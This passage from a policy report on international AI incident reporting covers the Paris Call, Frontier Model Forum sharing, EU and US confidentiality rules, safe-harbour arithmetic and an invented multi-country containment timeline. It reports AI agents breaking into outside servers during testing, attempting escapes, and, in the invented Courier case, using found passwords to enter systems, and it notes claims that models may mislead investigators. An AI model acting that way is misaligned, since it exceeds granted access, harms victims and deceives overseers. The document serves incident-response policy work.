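Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures. Some of these failures do no harm, so no one has to report them, but other users could still learn from them.

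The pilot could work without the United States or China, because even three countries could pool their reports about a model and take them to its developer. The pilot would be much more useful if a few developers joined from the start.

AsiaOne's account gives no start date and names no countries that have agreed to take part. Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries lead particular tasks, which could help the pilot start quickly because three governments can agree on a form more easily than 22.

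### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the next meeting on 9 November, with about 50 people taking part by video. It produced a declaration that France calls the Paris Call and the Government of the Netherlands published online as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories include companies, unlike those of the Call for Control.

The Dutch list of 10 November has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the same promise about incidents four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that evening, lists six countries and ten companies. It leaves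 out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI. France may have announced a list before some signatures arrived.

The signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alert systems "essential" and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The next passage mentions most of what a cross-border warning would need, including a shared way of classifying incidents and timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may follow. This information could pass between governments, between companies, or between the two.

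In this passage, however, the signatories only "recognize the value" of doing these things and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They don't say that they will send the information. The language is firmer elsewhere, where developers commit to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels. The declaration mentions the institute network only for making tests more comparable, so the alerts would have to be handled some other way.

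### Who is missing

The table shows surprisingly little overlap between the founders of the institute network, plus China, and the signatories of the two declarations on the dates given.

| Country or body | Institute network, founders, November 2024 | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | yes | no |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes |
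| China | no | no | no |
| European Commission | yes | yes | no |
| France | yes | no | yes |
| Japan | yes | no | yes |
| Kenya | yes | yes | no |
| Singapore | yes | yes | no |
| South Korea | yes | no | no |
| United Kingdom | yes | no | yes |
| United States | yes | no | no |

Canada is the only country in all three columns. Singapore proposed the most detailed plan for exchanging reports but was not on the Paris list twelve days later. The United States belongs to the network, which tests models, but has not joined either declaration, both of which mention incidents. The US government did take part in the Paris discussions, through Bessent.

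Stanciuc notes that two developers, Google and Meta, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither list includes Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did all sign a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but those dealt mainly with how companies assess and limit risk before release.

The gap matters most for models that people download. If a fault appeared in a Chinese open-weight model, thousands of organisations in the signatory countries might be using the model, and its developer would have made no commitments to any of them.

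### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon do share some information with their rivals through the Frontier Model Forum's six-company pilot. The voluntary agreement behind it covers three kinds of information:

- **Flaws in models**, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- **Threats to models**, such as the methods of someone trying to steal or manipulate one.
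- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep members within competition law, since regulators may object when rivals exchange information in private. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, they can use it to improve their filters, test their own models for the same weakness or prepare for a similar attack, but not to build a more capable product.

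If OpenAI found a phrase that made its agents ignore their limits, this agreement would let it tell Anthropic and Google quickly. The same phrase may work on other companies' models, so the warning could prevent harm in many countries without involving any government. This is probably the most useful kind of sharing in any of the arrangements.

The agreement is less suited to an agent's break-in. The "threats" category covers attacks on models, but in the Medicare intrusion an agent was the attacker. OpenAI could perhaps have described its agent's behaviour as a capability of concern, but the address of an Australian server fits none of the categories well. The nine uses in the Forum's published summary also don't include warning a victim, a customer or a government. A member that learned from a rival about a fault affecting hospitals might therefore need permission before telling any of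 them.

Little of this sharing is public. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but did not describe any of them or say how many warnings members had exchanged. It was still exploring how to share information with governments, and it wanted to add other leading developers.

The Forum also argues that near misses and early warning signs should usually be shared through voluntary channels like its own rather than in formal reports. If governments accept this but get no access to the Forum's channel, the six companies will know about near misses that Singapore's pilot is meant to share with everyone.

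### Who must phone whom tonight

Suppose an American developer finds late on a Friday that its model, running inside payroll software, has been sending employees' bank details to strangers. The software has customers in Canada, Chile, China and Kenya. The developer has signed the Paris Call and takes part in the Forum's pilot, so this is close to the best case under these arrangements.

| Customers in | Arrangement that might help | Who could phone | Do they have to? |
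|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Paris Call | the developer | no, and the text names no office to phone |
| Kenya | institute network | the US or UK institute, if it knows | no |
| China | US–China channel | the US government | unclear, because no criteria are public |
| Chile | none of them | the developer, or the US cyber agency through the CERT network | no |

The White House task force would expect the developer to tell federal officials, but none of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to notify another country. A conscientious developer might still call all four countries before midnight. It would have to find the phone numbers itself, and a CERT directory would help more than any of the declarations.

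The person who answers would also gain no new power over the developer. A Canadian official could use Canadian law against the payroll company, if that law covers the leak. The developer has promised to have a way to shut its model down, but the Paris Call does not let Canada or any other signatory require a shutdown.

The developer could also tell the other five companies in the Forum's pilot about the flaw. Those companies could check their own models by morning, and might learn of it before any of the governments whose citizens had lost their bank details.

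### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. That criticism seems fair, because the declaration sets no deadline for a warning and no penalty for failing to give one. A company could sign it, hide an incident for three months and plausibly claim that it had kept its word, because it had only recognised the value of sharing such information.

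The best reply is Wong's case for a pilot, which he expects would let countries learn what works and gain confidence in one another before they consider a wider framework. A treaty written today would have to set categories and deadlines that nobody has tried across borders. Governments may also be reluctant to promise to report embarrassing failures until they have seen how others handle such reports.

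The history of nuclear accidents supports both sides. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what countries should tell one another about radioactive releases that cross borders. The Soviet Union still did not promptly warn other countries about Chernobyl the next year. But the guidelines gave negotiators a text to start from, which helped governments adopt the binding Convention on Early Notification just five months after the accident.

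The voluntary text was useful because it was specific enough to turn into law. The Paris Call is not yet that specific. Singapore's pilot could become that specific if it produced a reporting form, a list of incidents that require a call, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The participants could also publish each participant's response times in surprise tests. If replies regularly took days, CeSIA would have better evidence for a binding rule.

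## Protecting what a report reveals

A developer that knows whom to notify still has to decide how much to tell them. The details that make a report useful can also harm the developer, its customers or the organisation its agent broke into.

### What a candid report exposes

| What the report reveals | Who might exploit it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as how the developer trains and monitors an unreleased model | rival companies | copy the methods |
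| Weaknesses in the model or in a victim's server | criminals, or the intelligence service of the state that receives the report | attack before anyone has fixed them |
| Personal data, such as users' conversations or records an agent read | blackmailers, or a government looking for its critics | identify and threaten people |
| Proof of what the company knew and when | people suing the company, regulators and prosecutors | show that it acted too slowly |

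Using a report as evidence is often legitimate. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed helps prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. If a company ignored alarms for a month, the people it harmed have a good claim to know that, but the company's lawyers will still advise it to put less in its reports.

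Sometimes the sensitive information in a report is about the victim. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described a security flaw in Services Australia's website. If OpenAI had sent the same email to a third country, it would have revealed to outsiders how to get in.

Beyond regulation, incident information can help estimate risks for insurance policies (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025), so a company may worry that a frank report will raise its premiums.

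In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed these incentives at a closed meeting in London. According to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of the meeting by the nonprofit The Future Society, harsh penalties discourage disclosure and compulsory reporting can produce paperwork with no useful lessons, but companies may keep serious harms to themselves if reporting is voluntary. Confidentiality clauses also typically stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can tell whether a fault began in the base model or in the product.

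Nobody can count the reports that companies decided not to write, so the size of this effect is a guess.

### What the EU can pass on

EU officials who handle an AI incident report must follow Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025 (Article 113). They must protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and legal proceedings. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Deletion protects companies, but it could also remove records that would have connected a new incident with an earlier one.

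Paragraph 4 of the article preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Suppose the AI Office learns that a model used in Brazilian hospitals has been sending patients' files to strangers. It could probably tell Brazil immediately which model was responsible and what to disconnect, but it would need an arrangement with the Brazilian regulator to send the developer's confidential analysis of the cause. Negotiating one during an emergency would take too long, so the EU would have to make the arrangement in advance.

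The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that the EU could use paragraph 5 to share reports with American regulators. But the paragraph only permits sharing ("may"), so a country with a confidentiality arrangement still has no right to receive anything.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes Article 78 more broadly, arguing that it appears to balance secrecy against enforcement but is lopsided in practice. The post proposes giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. This would help an authority get the evidence, but a foreign government would still rely on that authority to pass it on.

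### What US states can pass on

The three US state laws on AI incidents all keep reports out of reach of public-records requests, which journalists and rival companies could otherwise use to get them. They differ in where officials may send a report:

| State | Permitted recipients | First public summary of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California | legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | from January 2027 |
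| Illinois | the same | by January 2029 |
| New York | "other governmental entities", at the office's discretion | from January 2028 |

The California row comes from the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, and the Illinois row from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York row comes from a summary of the RAISE Act by IRMI, an insurance publisher. Only New York's wording looks broad enough to include a foreign government. The public summaries won't help much with warnings because they appear once a year and contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

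California's list also leaves out other developers. The Institute for Law & AI recommends letting the state send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness and share reports with other US states that offer equivalent confidentiality. The proposal doesn't mention foreign authorities. California could send a report to the federal government, but a federal agency might not pass it on to them.

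An exemption from public-records law also doesn't protect a report from disclosure in a lawsuit. A victim who sues the developer can ask the judge to order the company to produce its own copy. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue over a breach of its reporting rules, but it preserves the rights they already had. A developer's lawyers will therefore assume that a plaintiff may read the report.

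### When a foreign government asks for the logs

A government that receives a short warning may want the developer's logs, but data laws can prevent the developer from sharing them. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Brazilian prosecutor investigating a Chinese model would therefore need Beijing's consent to get the logs.

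In the EU, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The company may have another legal ground for the transfer, but its lawyers will need time to find it. US law generally bars online services from giving the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments without such an agreement or the customer's consent. It is less clear how that law applies to conversations with a chatbot.

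These rules are a weaker excuse when the incident happened in the developer's own test. The logs of OpenAI's Medicare run presumably contained no customer's messages, so OpenAI could have shared the agent's commands with Services Australia after removing any personal details.

### China's two-day rule

The fear that a government will use reports for attacks is strongest about China. Under a rule in force since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so the ministry can learn of a flaw long before a fix exists. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises the rule article by article, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the deadline as current.

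The rule's first famous test was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to keep records. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the ministry said another organisation told it about the flaw that day.

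On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares threat information. Alibaba said its staff had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

Alibaba had done what coordinated disclosure requires by telling the people who could fix the flaw. The law firm Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products* explains that the Chinese rule also requires this, since a supplier that finds a flaw in somebody else's component must immediately notify the component's maker. The ministry complained that Alibaba had not also told the ministry. If Alibaba had done so within two days, Chinese officials would have known by 26 November, 13 days before the public.

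The suspension shows that the ministry wanted early knowledge and would punish a company for withholding it. Alibaba never gave the ministry early notice, so we can't tell from the suspension what it would have done with the information.

### Do reported flaws reach China's hackers?

Other evidence suggests that they do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. A later investigation by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion, according to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*.

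The legal publication Lawfare describes how reported flaws might reach China's Ministry of State Security, since companies must submit them through official agencies with links to the ministry. Employees of i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, also believed that provincial security agencies passed attack methods shown at a hacking competition to contractors. These employees were closer to the system than any outside researcher, but they were describing a competition rather than mandatory reporting, and they may have been repeating gossip.

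In 2017, researchers had already noticed that a vulnerability database run by the ministry usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was slow to publish some that Chinese hackers were using.

None of this shows that a particular flaw passed from a company's compulsory report to a Chinese attack. Chinese hackers also have other sources. Risky Bulletin's *APTs go after the React2Shell vulnerability within hours* reports that in December 2025 at least two Chinese groups began exploiting a flaw within hours of its publication. Because attackers can use public information this quickly, a rise in Chinese attacks could have causes other than the reporting rule. The rule could still contribute, since a flaw is more useful to an attacker before anyone else knows about it.

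The ministry also has a defensive reason to want early reports, because it can use them to warn Chinese companies. But because the ministry has links to the intelligence service, a foreign developer would be unwise to send it instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

The same rule could block warnings from China. The security company Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that the rule prohibits disclosure to foreign entities, although its text makes an exception for the maker of the affected product. If a Chinese hospital found hidden text that made an American model leak files, it could tell the model's developer, but it could not tell Kenya's response team until the flaw was public. The rule may not cover a model's tendency to obey hidden text, though, because its term "network product" was written with software and equipment in mind.

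How much an intelligence service gains from an AI report depends partly on who can fix the fault. If the developer of a hosted model adds a working filter within hours, a report sent two days later mostly describes a problem that has already been fixed. But a report about an open-weight model stays useful to attackers for as long as people run the old copy.

### What the United States does with flaws

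The US government keeps some flaws for its own hackers as well. A committee of agencies weighs each flaw's benefit for spying or military use against the danger of leaving the public exposed. Recorded Future describes this review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, as designed to be transparent and generally in favour of disclosure. The first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that the government had previously decided to keep. The count did not include the flaws it was still keeping.

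Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. In May 2017 criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and many companies around the world, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier.

The American process differs from China's mainly because it covers flaws the government finds or buys. No general US law requires companies to report every unfixed flaw within two days. The difference has narrowed for AI incidents, because the White House now expects developers to report them to federal officials immediately.

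Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's server during a test. The company follows the White House's instruction and describes how the agent got in. The NSA, one of the agencies that receive voluntary incident reports, could then have a way into the server before China knew about the break-in. The equities process wouldn't clearly apply, since the agent may have exploited the ministry's bad settings rather than a flaw in a product. In December's cryptography case, too, the companies told the US government first.

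Europe had a similar argument in 2023, when dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the Cyber Resilience Act's plan to require early reports of exploited flaws, partly because governments might use the reports for surveillance. The final law's reporting rule covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, a much narrower group than China's rules cover.

A developer can reduce this danger by telling the victim before it tells its own government, or at least at the same time. US diplomats need to know that an American AI agent entered a Chinese server, but they don't need the commands that would let someone repeat the break-in.

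### A short alert and a restricted annex

The most practical remedy is to split every report into a short alert that recipients can act on and a technical annex, as a developer would for an unfixed flaw. The annex contains the exploit, the logs and the developer's analysis, and goes to a few named people under Traffic Light Protocol labels.

An alert without trade secrets or personal data can also legally cross a border without the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires for protected material. The developer could mark the first page of every EU report as suitable for any affected government, so the AI Office would not have to ask during an emergency.

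Governments without access to the annex can't check the alert, and they are likely to be those with the fewest specialists and the weakest ties to the developer. These governments could name a team they trust in another country to read the annex for them. For example, a small Pacific state might rely on an Australian team to confirm that a warning was genuine.

Deciding what belongs in the annex also takes time, and a cautious legal department could move everything into it. A fixed template would limit both problems by requiring certain details in every alert, such as the model's name and the time of the event, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident.

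### Removing names and using a clearing house

An intermediary could remove the reporter's name before sharing a report. The Future Society recommends trusted bodies that collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymised or aggregated form. It bases this proposal on information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in one industry exchange security warnings.

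Anonymity works better for aircraft pilots than for AI developers. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft, but only six companies take part in the Frontier Model Forum's trial. A rival reading an anonymous report from that group would need only one or two technical details to identify the developer. Removing the model's name as well would make the report nearly useless to a hospital that wants to know whether it runs that model. It makes more sense to remove the names of engineers, customers and victims but keep the model's version.

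The Frontier Model Forum is already a kind of clearing house. It argues that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. But its members are the companies whose failures it hears about, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the Forum's sharing agreement worked in detail. A neutral clearing house would need money that didn't come mainly from developers, and staff able to question a developer's account.

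The body that receives the reports would be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose unfixed weaknesses in every major model. It should therefore delete exploit details once developers have dealt with them. Its location matters because a court or intelligence agency in the host country might demand its files. Washington and Beijing may be more likely to agree on Singapore as the host than on the United States or China.

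### How aviation separates safety from blame

Aviation has dealt with the fear of blame for decades, with one system for accidents and another for near misses.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's aviation agency ICAO, covers accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent future accidents, and they must stay separate from proceedings to assign blame or liability. Investigators don't give courts certain records, such as cockpit recordings and witness statements, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the damage to the current investigation and future ones.

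The annex also has a notification rule that has no equivalent for AI incidents. The country where an accident happens must promptly tell the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. Each may send a representative to the investigation, with advisers from its industry. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare intrusion, and a US representative would have taken part with help from OpenAI's engineers. Australia would still have needed OpenAI to tell it about the intrusion, because a leak of statistics from a server is much easier to miss than an aircraft accident.

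The separation doesn't stop prosecutions. In 2006 a business jet and an airliner collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, and Brazilian courts later convicted the jet's two American pilots. Despite the annex's protections, pilots who know of such cases may be less frank with safety investigators abroad.

The system for reporting near misses grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. After the crash, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started collecting confidential reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in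 1976 because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone.

The process is simple:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, with contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof of the report and removes identifying details from its records.
4. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

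A report sent within ten days can spare its author a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

NASA's system mostly protects individuals, but in AI the reporter would usually be a company. An engineer who reports a mistake deserves more protection than an employer that ran an unmonitored agent. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer match. It lets an airline avoid a fine if the airline reports an unintentional violation before the regulator finds out, stops it immediately and carries out an agreed repair plan. An AI regulator could copy those conditions almost unchanged.

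### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, applies several of these ideas to AI. GovAI recommends:

1. Making developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Covering what models do while a company is still training or testing them, or using them only in-house.
3. Having outsiders investigate any case that is serious enough, even if it was only a near miss.
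4. Making it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Setting out which records developers have to keep.
6. Testing safe harbour arrangements, which limit penalties for those who report early and candidly.
7. Requiring developers to plan repairs, checking that they carry them out, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would have helped most in the 2026 cases, because OpenAI's break-ins and Anthropic's visa applications all happened during training or testing. The fourth would help victims find the responsible developer without waiting for that developer to search its logs.

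The first is more controversial. The Future Society and the Frontier Model Forum both prefer voluntary channels for near misses. CSET proposes compulsory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for the rest, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases. GovAI's view is stronger for near misses that involve somebody else's system. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare learned of the attempts on its controls about three months late because OpenAI was using its own threshold. A failed escape inside a company's own sandbox is a better candidate for a voluntary report.

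### What a safe harbour gains and costs

A safe harbour works if it makes reporting cheaper than hiding. Suppose a developer would owe $30 million in fines and $20 million in compensation if an incident came out. If the developer hides it, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and the developer then pays the full $50 million plus a penalty for hiding it.

Let R be the loss from reporting an incident, p the chance that others discover it if it is hidden, L the loss from discovery apart from any penalty, and S the penalty for hiding it. Reporting has the smaller expected loss if R < p(L + S), so the penalty must exceed R/p − L.

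| Policy | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty for hiding must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $50 million | 10% | $450 million |
| Safe harbour waives the fines | $20 million | 10% | $150 million |
| No safe harbour, better detection | $50 million | 25% | $150 million |
| Both | $20 million | 25% | $30 million |

In this example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 25% does as much as forgiving all the fines, without reducing accountability. Better logs, independent investigators and outside researchers like those at Transluce could raise that chance.

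California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too low in every row. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, could be enough, but only if the law clearly required the developer to report that incident.

Real companies also care about their reputation and can't know the chance of discovery in advance. The arithmetic still suggests that a safe harbour must be paired with a serious penalty for not reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, combines liability protection for those who take part with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

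A safe harbour mainly disadvantages victims and anyone who wants to deter carelessness. If a developer could escape liability just by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to monitor its agents. It might also report everything, important or not, to get the protection.

A narrow version of the protection would avoid most of this. It could reduce the fines a regulator imposes and stop the regulator from treating the first report as an admission, without affecting victims' claims. Courts could still use the underlying logs, which the developer would have to preserve. The developer should lose the protection if it acted deliberately, hid important facts or failed to warn the victim.

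The protection also needs a deadline. If Australia had offered protection for ten days after discovery, as the American aviation system does, OpenAI would have had until 22 August to report the Medicare intrusion. It sent its email 19 days after that date, so it would not have qualified.

The EU already has a small part of such a system. Under its code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them instead of punishing them. The Office could do this through guidance, without a new law.

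But its promise wouldn't bind a court in Texas or a prosecutor in Brazil. A developer whose model failed in thirty countries would have to consider how the harshest of them might treat anything it wrote down. Governments that join Singapore's proposed pilot could agree not to use one another's first reports as evidence against the sender, while staying free to investigate the incident themselves. Keeping those reports out of private lawsuits would require separate protection in each country's law, which a parliament could reasonably refuse where people had been hurt.

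## Containing the model in every country, with a worked timeline

The recipients of a warning still have to stop the model from doing more harm. None of them can do this alone for a model used worldwide, because developers, deployers, governments and cloud hosts (companies that run a developer's model on their own servers and sell access to it) each control different ways of stopping it.

### What each party can switch off

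| Who | What they can do | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | roll its service back to an earlier version | fine-tuned copies, other hosts' copies and products that ask for the faulty version by its exact number |
| Developer | disable one tool, such as web browsing | other tools that reach the same systems |
| Developer | suspend a customer's account | the same fault in every other account |
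| Developer | stop serving customers in one country | agents that work for customers elsewhere |
| Cloud host | withdraw the version from its own customers | the version on every other host |
| Deployer | switch its product to another model and cancel the agent's passwords | other deployers' products |
| Government | order a company to act, or block a service | everything outside its jurisdiction |

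Restricting a model in one region only partly protects that region. If a developer stops serving customers in Kenya, an agent working for a customer in Spain can still break into a Kenyan server. To protect Kenya, the developer has to limit what its agents can do everywhere.

Most of these measures stop short of a full shutdown. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three things an operator can restrict without changing the model: where people use it, what tools it has, and what it has permission to do. For example, a hospital could keep using an agent that summarises documents but remove its web access.

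Deployers can decide on such steps in advance. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, recommends drawing up a decision tree that shows what a company can isolate without breaking its service and what would happen if it did nothing. Saul also wants companies to list every key and account their AI systems use. Without that list, a deployer might replace a faulty agent but leave its passwords working.

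### Stopping the model without losing the evidence

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA wants organisations to contain intrusions by AI agents faster. But a hurried response can destroy the records of what an agent did. Security Magazine reports that cyber agencies, in a joint advisory on malicious intruders, identified mistakes such as blocking an intruder's servers too early, which stops defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing, and failing to save logs. The advisory also says that an intruder who notices the response may change tactics. That is less of a worry with an agent that has gone wrong by accident, but lost logs are just as hard to replace.

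NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. If that means machines that are deleted after each task, shutting down an agent could erase its working files. It is safer to disconnect the machine from the network, freeze it and copy its contents.

Investigators can't rely solely on the agent's account of what happened. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

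Lifting a restriction too early is another mistake. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containing a threat from removing it, and points out that ending containment before the threat is removed exposes everyone to it again. The paper is about catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, but the point also applies to a faulty office assistant. This advice is harder to follow across borders because each country decides for itself when the danger has passed, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok.

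For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can reset quickly, like the halts in share trading when prices swing too far. For example, an AI agent could automatically lose web access whenever it uses a password its operator did not give it.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the model. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US agencies want developers to have "shut down policies" and to involve executives more in pausing and restarting projects. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Security Magazine that response plans should also spell out who may order a network shutdown and how the organisation will protect that person from the political consequences. Waiting for an executive could delay a shutdown by hours, so a developer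 could let its duty officer stop a model alone and require an executive's approval only to restart it.

### An invented case in six countries

The following case is invented. Larkfield, an American developer, releases version 3.2 of its office agent, Courier, on Monday 1 March 2027. It sells Courier directly and through two cloud hosts, A and B. Deployers also build it into products such as accounting software. Each host keeps its own customers' logs, which Larkfield can't see.

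Version 3.2 has a fault. When a website refuses it access, it sometimes searches its user's files for a password and tries it. By 9 March it has entered six systems:

| Country | System | How the agent's user got Courier |
|---|---|---|
| France | a shipping company's bookings | directly from Larkfield |
| Canada | a university's file store | directly from Larkfield |
| Germany | a hospital's orders | through host A |
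| Japan | a car-parts maker's stock list | in accounting software on host B |
| Palmera | a port's cargo records | in logistics software on host B |
| Isola | a health ministry's documents | in logistics software on host B |

Palmera and Isola are invented countries, and neither has a government office for AI. Palmera has a national CERT, but Isola doesn't.

Hour 0 is 08:00 UTC on Tuesday 9 March, midnight in California, when the French shipping company phones Larkfield's duty desk about strange logins. Courier's web requests include its name and a session number, so the duty officer finds the session within an hour, saves the logs and freezes the agent. By hour 4, Larkfield has found the Canadian case in its own logs, host A has found the German one, and Larkfield has phoned both victims.

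All three agents were using Larkfield's browser tool, so Larkfield suspects the tool. At hour 5, Larkfield and host A turn it off. At hour 6, Larkfield sends this alert:

> This notice, sent at 14:00 UTC on 9 March 2027, is marked **TLP:AMBER**, and response teams may forward it to affected organisations in any country. Our AI agent Courier 3.2, released on 1 March, entered outside systems in France, Germany and Canada, using passwords it had found in customers' files. Nobody told it to do this, and we expect cases elsewhere. **We ask recipients to save Courier's logs, then stop Courier 3.2 from opening outside websites.** We also ask them to look for logins since 1 March from the attached addresses. We suspect the browser tool but have not confirmed this. It has been off on our service and host A since 13:00 UTC. Host B uses a different browser tool, and we know of no cases there. We will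 send the next update at 20:00 UTC, with or without news. The Larkfield duty desk is available at all hours on +1 555 0100, and the case number to quote is 0309.

Larkfield sends the alert to the three victims, their national CERTs, both cloud hosts and every deployer on its customer list. It also alerts the EU's AI Office, the White House task force and CISA, and asks CISA to forward the alert to every other national CERT. Rival developers get a description of the behaviour without the addresses, so they can check their own agents.

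### From the first alert to day 30

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 9 | CISA forwards the alert to other national CERTs, including those of Japan and Palmera |
| Hour 12 | Larkfield sends its promised update, which has no news |
| Hour 28 | Palmera's CERT finds Courier's logins on the port's server and phones Larkfield |
| Hour 30 | host B searches its logs and finds the cases in Palmera, Japan and Isola |
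| Hour 32 | Larkfield corrects its alert |
| Hour 33 | Larkfield and host A return to version 3.1 |
| Hour 36 | host B withdraws version 3.2 |
| Hour 40 | Palmera's government blocks Courier |
| Day 4 | Larkfield files its first report with the AI Office |
| Day 12 | the last deployer with a fine-tuned copy replaces it |
| Day 16 | Larkfield releases a repaired version, 3.3 |
| Day 30 | Larkfield closes the case |

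While this is going on, several legal deadlines run in parallel:

| Report | Who owes it | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand | Larkfield | hour 0 | immediately |
| NIS2 early warning | French shipping company | hour 0 | hour 24 |
| NIS2 early warning | German hospital | hour 4 | hour 28 |
| Data breach notice under EU privacy law | German hospital | hour 4 | hour 76 |
| First report under the EU's AI code of practice | Larkfield | hour 0 | hour 120 |

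The NIS2 deadlines apply if the intrusions count as significant, and the privacy deadline applies if the agent read personal data that could put people at risk. The code's five-day limit applies if the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The hospital's staff may therefore have to write to two authorities while they are still changing passwords. Larkfield can help by sending them the times of the logins and a list of the files the agent opened, ready to copy into both reports.

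None of these deadlines requires anyone to tell Palmera or Isola.

### Correcting the first finding

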